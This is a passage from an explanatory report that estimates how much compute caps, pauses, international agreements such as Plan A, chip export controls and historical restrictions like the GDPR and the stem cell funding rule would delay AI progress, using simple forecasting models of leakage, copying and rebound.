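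He concludes that a government that wants to slow AI should concentrate on efficiency. At his central estimate, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. That figure is small only because the estimate is barely above 1, the threshold for an explosion. His 95% interval runs from 0.45, where no policy is needed, to 2.52, where a government would have to lower the return by 60%. The paper doesn't estimate what it would take to delay a milestone by a given number of years, which is a different question from how to prevent an explosion.

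We can infer little from this result about cuts in compute, because Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but leaves out the compute for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His conditions for an explosion also don't depend on the amount of compute, so in the model a one-off cut would slow an explosion but not prevent it. To prevent one in the model, a policy would have to change how much each round of research improves efficiency.

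### Capping research compute directly

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a limit on the compute that each company may use for research in a year. Final training runs account for only about 10% of research compute, according to an estimate for one company in one year, so a limit on training runs alone would leave most of the search for better algorithms untouched. (It would still have some effect on that search, because some methods work only at large scale.)

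The proposal has three layers. A hard cap limits the research compute a company may use. Below the cap, a tax rises with the amount used, and its threshold is high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on individual training runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. A regulator would count operations, including those in failed runs, and could raise a company's cap if the company showed that it could manage faster progress safely.

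The AI Futures Project suggests regulating the share of compute that companies devote to each use, instead of the amount. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. The project assumes that the published safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would.

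The forecast depends heavily on whether the cut leaves research with a fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of the company's total. Suppose a company used half of its compute for research and now has the equivalent of 10%. With ξ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the formula gives a slowdown factor of 3.5 for this fivefold cut if research compute then stays constant. But a fixed share grows with the company's stock of chips. If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects for leading AI chips in general, research compute returns to its old level after about two years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related weakness, which is that most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability, when it is less useful.

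A cap on the amount of research compute doesn't weaken in this way unless the regulator raises it. If research compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and the cap rises by 50% a year, horizon growth falls to a quarter of its normal rate under the proportional rule. The tax's effect lies somewhere in between, because companies will pay more for research compute as it becomes more valuable. All these figures assume that companies comply and that no one outside the policy makes up the lost progress.

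### How fast software is improving

Estimates of software progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training compute needed for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Cost of running models at a fixed benchmark score, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Progress implied by METR's time horizons (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
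| Range in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold |
| Rough current rate in the forum analysis | 10-fold |

Tadepalli cites the first two estimates. The third includes improvements made after a model's initial training, which may be why its upper limit is so high.

The rate affects each answer differently. The next table uses hardware growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, as in the running example. For the tenfold cut, it also assumes that ξ is 0.6 and that research effort has been doubling every year, which determines β. The last row is deliberately extreme.

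| Software progress a year | Hardware growth stops, software unaffected | Tenfold cut, then frozen | Compute growth halves, software follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | N = 2.3 | N = 5.7 | N = 2 |
| 10-fold | N = 1.6 | N = 4.9 | N = 2 |
| 60-fold | N = 1.3 | N = 4.5 | N = 2 |

If software progress doesn't depend on compute, a faster rate makes limits on hardware much less effective. The effect on the tenfold cut is smaller in this table, but the analysts name the current rate of software progress as the main source of their interval of 3.5 to 8. In the last column, the factor stays at 2 because the model assumes compute drives all software progress. Fast software progress makes that assumption riskier because it leaves more room for an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

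Compute may also have contributed more to past software progress than these estimates suggest. Compute and software improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused a given gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that this biases estimates of the returns to software research upwards. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low.

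*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also notes that software and training compute are interchangeable only if an algorithm helps equally at every scale. All the formulas for effective compute in this section assume that it does. Tadepalli cites an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that casts doubt on this assumption. Gundlach's team retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else about 2.6, or 9% a year.

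If that result holds for current methods, a company that loses most of its compute would also lose part of the benefit of its existing algorithms. The slowdown would then be larger than the formula predicts, at least until researchers find methods that suit less compute.

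## How much of a slowdown is undone by rivals, evasion and later catch-up?

The slowdown factors so far describe a company or country that obeys the policy. But a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone usually covers the whole world, so its date is the year the first developer gets there, whether or not the policy applies to that developer.

Suppose a strict policy slows the leader in the running example to a fifth of its normal speed (r = 0.2). The leader has 4 orders of magnitude to cover and now arrives in year 20. A rival outside the policy is 0.6 orders of magnitude behind and gains 0.8 a year, so

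rival's arrival = (4 + 0.6) / 0.8 = year 5.75

The policy delays the leader by 16 years but the world by only 1.75 years. The difference is due to leakage, which is continued progress by actors or in activities the policy does not reach. Once r falls below about 0.7, a stricter policy does not delay the world any further, because the rival arrives first.

Leakage also removes most of the late tail that a wide range of policy factors creates. With r uniform between 0.05 and 1, the leader had a 10% chance of arriving after year 27.6. With this rival in the model, the first arrival anywhere in the world can't be later than year 5.75. Forecasters who allow for drastic policies therefore need to specify which developers those policies would restrict.

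### Followers that copy

The calculation assumes that the rival would go on at 0.8 a year whatever the leader did. But followers copy, and a slower leader gives them less to copy. Let a be the rival's own research speed and δ the share of the gap that it closes by copying each year:

rival's speed = a + δ × gap

The initial gap is 0.6 and the rival's speed is 0.8 a year. If half of that speed comes from copying, the rival passes the slowed leader after about 1.6 years, then continues at 0.4 a year because it has nobody left to copy. If three quarters comes from copying, its own research only matches the slowed leader's speed, so the rival never gets ahead.

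| Share of the rival's initial speed from copying | World's arrival | World's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | year 5.75 | 1.75 years |
| Half | year 10.8 | 6.8 years |
| Three quarters or more | year 20 | 16 years |

The same policy on the same leader can therefore delay the world by anywhere from under 2 years to 16 years, depending on a share that nobody observes directly.

Gan uses a similar rule in a model where the follower's own research speeds up as compute and capability grow. A follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because copying contributes less as the gap closes. The model fits those two figures only if copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, though, and the share is sensitive to them. In a version with constant speeds, a lead of 4 months instead of 6 implies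 a share of 94%, and a lead of 8 months implies 58%. A share of 58% moves the world's arrival in the running example from year 20 to year 12.7.

In the model, a leader can slow down alone by a factor of 2.6 before its lead is gone. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into capability research and takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it cuts the research share to 0.85%, it takes 47 months, and the follower draws level just as the leader finishes. In a variant with a research share of 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

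### How much Chinese developers depend on American work

In late 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk analyzed how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. It estimated that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The smaller figure is based on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, measured by release date. Release dates probably understate the American lead, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The writer would add two months to account for this, but the headline figures don't seem to include them.

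The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which started from the gap in compute. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that Chinese developers win back about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch observed. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates vary widely.

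ChinaTalk suspects that the true dependence is larger, because distillation is only one way to follow. Training data and practice environments for AI systems become much cheaper a few months after American companies first buy them. Research ideas also spread through publications and conversation, and some models or secrets may be stolen. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies make up the difference by using compute more efficiently, since companies with more compute can run more experiments and efficient methods spread in both directions.

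Anthropic says Chinese developers are not far behind in model intelligence, even though democracies have a substantial lead in compute. In a statement quoted by ThePrint, it attributes this to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. The company has an interest in this debate and favours stricter protection of the American lead, so its explanation needs independent support.

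American companies have begun to block distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reports early evidence that its measures cut the data lost this way by 90–99%, but it expects others to find ways around them. If the measures work, the American lead should grow. They would also make a unilateral slowdown less lasting, because a follower that no longer copies the leader does not slow down when the leader does.

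ChinaTalk applies these estimates to two policies. One restricts what American companies can use for research, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. The writer expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability requires multiplying compute, so losing a large share of compute shortens the lead less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, which is a little over three months per doubling. Halving American compute would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, and a tenfold cut would shorten it by about 11.

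That calculation assumes a one-time proportional cut, after which American compute grows as fast as Chinese compute. A cap that stopped American growth would shrink the American lead further. If Chinese compute grew 2.3-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI expects the world's stock of leading chips to grow, it would match a frozen American stock in 3.3 years.

The other policy lets companies develop models as before but delays their release. If following American work is worth about six months to Chinese developers, a further six-month delay deprives them of about six months of new models to learn from. The gap might stay the same or widen. But this policy doesn't slow capability growth inside the leading companies. The policy multiplier for a release delay should therefore be close to 1 for a milestone such as the Automated Coder, which a company can reach before it releases anything.

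The analysis concludes that the United States could regulate on its own with less risk to its lead than many people think. That conclusion seems reasonable for slowdowns that last months, but it doesn't show that a unilateral policy could delay AI progress worldwide by many years. The estimates cover the present gap and how much copying contributes to it, not how fast Chinese companies would advance over a decade with little to copy, a growing supply of their own chips and perhaps AI systems that do much of the research. Nobody has measured the value of a in the formula above, and over a decade it matters more than the initial gap.

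### Plan A and its assumptions

If rivals limit what one country can achieve alone, a long delay requires an agreement with them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed scenario of such an agreement. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

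Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the design. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then find the existing chips, mostly in very large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other country's inspectors can audit. Companies keep training and selling AI under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it at the level of top human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on the safety of more capable ones.

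The project expects the governments to locate about 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is the plan's main allowance for evasion, and the authors calculate that a hidden project with so little compute would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. In the branch of the scenario where China runs one, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million. The plan is temporary because a hidden project could still become a threat eventually. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two: agreements tend to decay, hidden projects keep advancing, and better chips and algorithms gradually make dangerous training runs possible on modest hardware.

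The ten-year delay depends on several assumptions:

- The American government acts with unusual foresight. The scenario stipulates this, while other countries respond as the authors think they realistically would.
- China agrees because it shares some of the fears and because an enforced tie is better for it than losing the race.
- Equipment to monitor data centres, which does not exist yet, is ready within one to two years.
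- Researchers don't discover a method that makes large data centres unnecessary.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed most sharply about the last assumption. The plan makes AI research public, so hidden projects can use it too. One commenter thought researchers would probably find and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted strict limits on spreading such knowledge. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is consistent with the experiment by Gundlach's team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was open to stricter limits but worried that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The 90% figure describes past methods and doesn't rule out a different kind of algorithm, so any delay that relies mainly on limiting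 chips still has a serious gap.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, finds a lot of detail on making compute visible and deterring cheats, but no procedure for making decisions. This matters for the forecast because the date depends on how fast the ceiling on capability rises. If the two governments can't agree on when to raise it, progress may stop for longer than the plan intends, or the agreement may collapse.

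Some proposed delays could last longer than ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades, so it would need to last longer than Plan A. One of Plan A's authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, an agreement with a ten-year term lasts an average of 7.2 years before this happens or the term ends.

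### What a collapse would release

Plan A handles evasion by holding back software progress and getting most of its progress from more compute, because algorithms spread easily while inspectors can watch data centres. This creates another problem if the agreement collapses, since all that compute becomes available for a race.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if software progress stopped around 2030, just before AI systems could start to improve their own software rapidly, but compute kept growing.

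1. From 2030 to the start of 2033, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. That makes about 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.
2. From 2033 to 2040, it grows by the same again, through one more year at 0.7 and six at about 0.2.
3. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. This is close to the sixfold slowdown that the forum analysis found for a tenfold cut.
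4. If the agreement collapses in 2033, the explosion is therefore 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. In 2040 it is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Rebound (faster progress after a restriction ends) could be even stronger because companies would have published algorithms that the agreement forbids them to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once.

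The figure of 600 is probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take time regardless of compute. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips will not produce it sooner. To fit a year of progress into a day, a developer would have to get around nearly every such delay, without time to check whether the workarounds succeed.

Even at full strength, this kind of rebound has little effect on the arrival year. If one year of work is left when the agreement collapses in 2033, the milestone arrives in 2033 instead of 2034, and most of the delay since 2030 remains. The objection is mainly about safety, since people would have two weeks instead of a year to notice that something was going wrong.

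Plan A addresses the risk that a slowdown agreement collapses through mutually assured compute destruction, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres, and both would fall back on reserves equal to the compute they held before the agreement. One of its authors concedes that without such arrangements, a collapse could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. He still favours building more compute, partly because it lets companies use safer but less efficient methods.

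Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a violator's data centres would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation within days, and the other country would have to respond almost at once. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks first, but here a government would have to attack first even though it expected to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the industry that AI had built, or the country that broke the agreement could soon replace what it lost. A government reluctant to do this might prefer to race.

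Even with better monitoring, governments may lack the political will to carry out the threat, so a forecaster who relies on the deterrent should estimate the chance that it works separately from the chance that it is adopted.

Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Less compute would then accumulate, and governments could later allow more if software proved the more dangerous route. If they instead began by allowing more chips, reversing course would mean destroying valuable data centres. But software is more likely to reach hidden projects, so this approach would mean more leakage in exchange for less rebound. Forethought leans towards starting with it, but is unsure which route is safer and supports the basic logic of Plan A.

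### Why a fixed limit weakens

A restriction can become less effective even if its terms stay the same and everyone obeys them. In the running example, software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, so a training run at a fixed compute limit uses about ten times as much effective compute after two and a half years. If the limit was meant to keep AI below some level of capability, governments have to keep lowering it.

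In Gan's model, monitoring rules have the same weakness. Both countries pause, and the capability gap between them stays fixed, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of full compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7 months.

Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect any violation within a year. That is just soon enough if the follower breaks the agreement on the first day. If the follower breaks it after 12 months and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they found out.

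Inspectors can work faster, but more intensive monitoring costs more. In Gan's example, deterring a violation requires an average detection rate of 0.032 per month at the start and 0.067 after two years. Neither country gains enough from the agreement to pay for a rate above 0.056. The required rate reaches that maximum after 18.9 months, the limit given earlier for voluntary cooperation, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. That limit falls to 10.9 months if a country needs two months to respond after detecting a violation, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

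The limit is shorter when the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for the agreement to start at all, given the assumed cost of monitoring. This is a problem for Plan A, which publishes algorithms and lets China's share of the world's compute approach that of the United States. Forethought also worries that China would be better placed to win a race after an agreement collapsed than it is today.

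Cooperation in Gan's example lasts longer, 25.5 months, if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, because each country then has more to gain from staying in. Governments could also prolong an agreement by tightening the detection standard over time or stopping compute from growing. The month figures are illustrative, but the direction of change should carry over to real agreements, provided that compute keeps growing and nothing else improves enough to compensate.

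A secret violation doesn't necessarily bring the world's arrival year forward either. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks the agreement on the first day and passes the leader, which waits out the full 36 months. The leader then restarts with much more compute and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The violation doesn't change that date, though the follower's temporary lead could be dangerous.

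### Delays that last and delays that disappear

How much a pause delays the arrival year depends on what accumulates during the pause. Suppose a three-year pause begins today in the running example, where hardware contributes 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and software 0.4. After the pause, both continue at their old rates, and developers can use everything that has accumulated.

| What the pause stops | Progress stored up after three years | Arrival | Lasting delay |
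|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training of more capable models | 3.0 | year 4 | none |
| Software research, while the chip stock grows | 1.8 | year 5.2 | 1.2 years |
| Growth of the chip stock, while software research continues | 1.2 | year 5.8 | 1.8 years |
| Both | 0 | year 7 | 3 years |

In the first row, a forecaster who looked at the best available model in year 3 would see no progress since the pause began and might conclude that the policy had delayed AI by three years. A year later, the milestone still arrives on its original date. In practice, companies would need months to train new models, and researchers might find fewer improvements if they could not test them at full scale, so some delay would probably remain, but it would be much shorter than the pause.

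Gan's model gives a similar result when compute also makes research faster. Without a pause, the final milestone arrives after 18 months. A 12-month pause at the start delays it by only 5.2 months, to month 23.2, because the work after the pause takes 11.2 months instead of 18. A 36-month pause delays it by 21.6 months, to month 39.6. Rebound can't offset more than the 18 months that the work would have taken without a pause, so in this model it erases more than half of a one-year pause but at most 15% of a ten-year pause.

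## What have real restrictions and pauses done to the pace of a technology?

In the best-measured cases outside AI, a law or funding rule cut new activity by roughly 30% to 60% where it applied. Researchers mostly measured that activity by counting apps or scientific papers, which is a poor guide to how far the most advanced work has progressed. None of these cases shows that a restriction delayed the world's most advanced work by many years.

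In these cases, a one-time loss from an existing stock gives a level factor, and a lower yearly flow of new work gives a rate factor. A rate factor on research differs from a rate factor on progress because of the diminishing returns described earlier.

### Apps after the GDPR

One of the largest measured effects comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It made apps more expensive to run and limited what developers could earn from users' data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about 32% between late 2017 and the end of 2018, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%.

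The first figure is a level factor of 0.68 on the number of apps. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so the level factor on usage was about 0.97. The drop in launches is a rate factor of 0.53, and it lasted at least until the data ended in late 2019. In a separate count, launches fell from 200,000 a quarter before the law to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, but Google had tightened its own review of new apps in the meantime.

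The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall. If developers could tell which apps would succeed, they would have given up only their weakest ideas, and the number of successful apps would have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues conclude that success is hard to predict, so a rule that prevents launches also prevents many successful products.

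A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone depends on the best system, and a restriction may reduce the quality of the best system much less than it reduces the number of systems. If app quality followed a bell curve, the best of 100,000 apps would typically be only about 0.15 standard deviations worse than the best of 200,000. A factor of 0.53 on launches therefore can't be used as a factor on progress at the AI frontier.

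It is also hard to tell how much of the decline the law caused. The GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data, and developers everywhere seem to have reacted. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps made in the EU left the store, and in six other countries, including Japan and India, the figure was between 38% and 50%. The researchers therefore had no unaffected group to compare with, and rely instead on the timing and on which apps left. Of the apps that asked for access to sensitive data, 30% disappeared within a quarter, against 16% of those that did not. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which makes a change in Google's own policies an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that the law had a large effect.

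A worldwide agreement on AI would be hard to evaluate for the same reason. The more developers it covered, the less leakage there would be, but the fewer unrestricted developers there would be to compare against when estimating what would have happened without it.

### Stem cells and the limits of a funding rule

In August 2001, the US government limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with non-federal money.

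*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much this slowed American research. It counted the later papers, from the United States and abroad, that cited 16 important early papers in the field. The comparison group was research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, which also took off in the United States in 1998 but faced no such restriction. If American scientists lost ground in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy is the likely reason.

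Relative to other countries, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–2003 and 29% below in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Counting each year's expected output equally, the shortfall adds up to

0.51 + 2 × 0.59 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.85 years of output

over seven years, an average rate factor of about 0.6. A forecaster who had assumed a permanent factor of 0.4, based on the first three years, would have been badly wrong by the seventh.

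The recovery came mostly from researchers who could find other money or partners. The top 25 universities recovered almost completely, and other American institutions only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, instead found no significant overall effect on American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. The United States produced 34% of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and somewhat more than its 29% share of other stem cell research.

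Both studies found an early lag and then a recovery, so their findings differ less than their headlines do. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the field's founding paper of 1998, so an early slump barely affects the total for the decade. Furman and colleagues had more early data because they counted every paper that built on the core discoveries, including those in neighbouring fields.

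Their method may also overstate the loss, because it compares the United States with countries the research could move to. Suppose the United States and the rest of the world would each have completed 100 projects, and the policy moves 10 of the American projects abroad. The United States then completes 90 and the rest of the world 110. The comparison shows the United States 18% behind, although it lost only 10% of its projects and the world as a whole lost none.

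There was some movement of this kind. Vakili and colleagues report that almost 30% of American papers in the field had foreign co-authors, disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. Inside the United States, work became concentrated in states that funded it. States provided $250 million in 2007, and California alone accounted for 30% of American papers.

Countries with stricter rules offer a more useful comparison for a legal limit on AI. In ten countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, laws or cultural norms constrained human embryonic stem cell research itself. Over more than a decade, these countries together produced 11% of the papers in that field, compared with 25% of those on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells. Their share was therefore about 0.4 times what their shares of the other two fields would suggest.

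The effect on world output depends on how much of the missing work other countries took up. The world factor is 1 if they took up all of it and a little over 0.8 if they took up none. We can't tell from the shares alone which is closer to the truth, and these countries may have differed in other ways. Still, the case suggests that one group of countries can hold back its own research for a long time without much effect on world output.

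| Restriction | What the researchers counted | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | apps available | level factor 0.68 |
| GDPR | usage of existing apps | level factor 0.97 |
| GDPR | new apps per quarter | rate factor 0.53 |
| US funding rule, 2001–2003 | American papers, relative to other countries | rate factor 0.4–0.5 |
| US funding rule, 2004–2007 | American papers, relative to other countries | rate factor 0.7 |
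| US funding rule, whole decade | American share of papers | about 1 |
| Constrained countries, whole decade | their share of papers | about 0.4 |

AI companies already rely on private money, so a limit on public funding would probably affect them even less than it affected Harvard. A cap on their compute would be harder to get around, but none of these cases closely resembles such a cap.

### Pauses without a measured effect

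The US pause on gain-of-function research looks more like the pauses people propose for AI. Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. The pause began in October 2014, according to a notice from the US health department, HHS. It stopped new federal funding for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible among mammals through the air. The government lifted it in 2017, when a new system for reviewing such projects was ready.

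The pause initially affected about two dozen studies. For those projects the rate factor may have been close to zero for up to three years, but the effect on the field is unknown. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on research that made pathogens stronger or weaker. Researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half. If the same share applied to the paused experiments, and all the American ones stopped and none moved abroad, global work on them would have run at half speed for about three years, a delay of 1.5 years. This is only a rough guide to how large the delay could have been. The report doesn't estimate how the pause affected the number of papers, and a count of papers would not show whether the most important experiments were among those that stopped.

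The pause also affected research outside its formal scope. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), scientists describe how changing policies delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. One reason rules in this area reach so far, according to Schuerger and colleagues, is that researchers use the same methods to strengthen and to weaken pathogens, and often can't predict which they will get. An AI rule that depended on what a training run might produce could similarly delay or discourage permitted runs, and a forecaster who counted only the forbidden runs would then set the multiplier too close to 1.

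In 2012, two research groups reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. According to Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, this led to an earlier, one-year moratorium on H5N1 research. That moratorium and the later three-year funding pause show that governments and scientists can halt a narrow line of work, but not how much the halts delayed its results.

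### Chip export controls

US export controls are the longest-running test of restrictions on AI itself. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since 2019 Chinese chipmakers have also had no access to EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

Such controls take time to work. In a 2025 forum exchange, a participant who had studied chip production estimated that buying and installing chips takes 6 to 12 months and developing a model on them takes another 6 to 18. Restrictions on chips would therefore start to affect AI models after one to two years. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment adopted in 2025 would affect models only around 2030. In the running example, where the milestone is due in year 4, chip controls adopted today could affect progress for two or three years before the milestone, while equipment controls would take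 effect too late. The other participant made a similar point about people who expect very capable AI by 2029 or 2030.

Equipment controls seem to have held back Chinese chipmaking. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, lacks EUV machines, so it exposes each chip repeatedly with older ones, which lowers output and leaves more chips defective. SMEE, a Chinese company founded to build lithography machines, had almost no market share after 23 years. The first participant expected the lack of EUV machines to last at least another five years. The second had thought a decade of heavy investment might overcome it, but deferred to the first on the technology. If the first is right, these controls have kept the rate factor for advanced chipmaking in China well below 1 for several years.

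The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to estimate, because no second China exists without the controls. The controls probably explain only part of the sixteenfold American advantage in compute, because American companies also invest more. On the Institute for Progress figures from the previous section, the effect depends on how large that part is:

| Part of the compute gap that the controls caused | Effect on Chinese AI, before any copying |
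|---|---|
| twofold | about 3 months |
| fourfold | 6.5 months |
| all of it (sixteenfold) | 13 months |

Copying then makes up part of this loss. These are level effects, which set China back by some amount without changing its rate of progress. If the controls had lowered that rate, China's lag behind the American frontier would grow every year for as long as they lasted. An average lag of some months, measured at one point in time, is consistent with either kind of effect.

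The multiplier for the world frontier is probably close to 1, because the chip export controls don't restrict the leading companies. It could be slightly above 1 if American companies buy the chips that Chinese ones can't, or below 1 if chipmakers lose revenue they would have spent on better designs. A delay of several months for Chinese developers therefore doesn't imply an equal delay in the forecast arrival year. The controls are better evidence about how fast a rival could catch up if the leader slowed down.

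### The company pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies have also paused some of their own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as a pause of a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI then released Astra, although outside testers had told the company they couldn't establish whether it was safe.

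More pauses followed. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, to last until safeguards improved rather than until a set date. Press reports said it had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training environments.

Could any of this show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index? The AI Futures Project's figure for the index was a rise of 15 points a year. If all progress at the frontier stopped for two weeks, the index would end up

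15 × 2/52 = 0.6 points

below its trend. The real pause covered one company and only part of its training, so the expected effect is smaller still. Research that continued during the pause could also make later training more productive, as in the earlier example where a pause on training alone caused no lasting delay.

An effect of 0.6 points is too small to detect. The frontier score rises only when someone releases a better model, and each new record lies somewhat above or below the trend. Suppose this scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points and companies set a new record four times a year. Even if the trend were known exactly, an analyst would need about 96 records, or 24 years of data, on each side of the pause to detect a shift of 0.6 points with the usual confidence. With one year of records on each side, an analyst could detect a pause only if it stopped the whole frontier for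 at least about ten weeks. The 2 points and the four records a year are invented, but the conclusion would hold unless the real scatter were several times smaller.

The index also tracks released models, so it can overstate or understate the pace of research. A company with finished models in reserve could pause training for months and still release a better model each quarter. If it withholds a finished model, the index falls below the trend even though the company has reached the new level internally. So a flat stretch in the index after September would not by itself show that research had slowed.

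Rivals also limit the effect of a pause. Rodriguez argues that if OpenAI paused for a month, its competitors would gain about a month on it, and more once AI systems do most of the research. If the leader is one month ahead and its rivals work at full speed, a two-week pause can delay the frontier by two weeks, but a three-month pause can delay it by only one month. The pauses of 2026 are evidence that companies will sometimes stop expensive work for safety reasons, but a forecaster can learn almost nothing from them about the size of a policy multiplier. The absence of a visible dip doesn't prove that pauses don't work.

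### Nuclear arms or nuclear energy?

Because there is so little direct evidence from AI, forecasters have to choose which other technologies to learn from, and that choice can determine how much slowdown they predict. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) discuss whether regulation could stop AI from making the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. They think AI regulation will probably resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Countries cooperate to control nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and more countries have acquired them over time.

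They argue that governments would be tempted to loosen or ignore restrictions on advanced AI. A country that forgoes nuclear power can burn other fuels, but one that forgoes advanced AI might give up enormous economic gains and leave its adversaries with a decisive military advantage. Enforcement would also require more and more surveillance as better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training.

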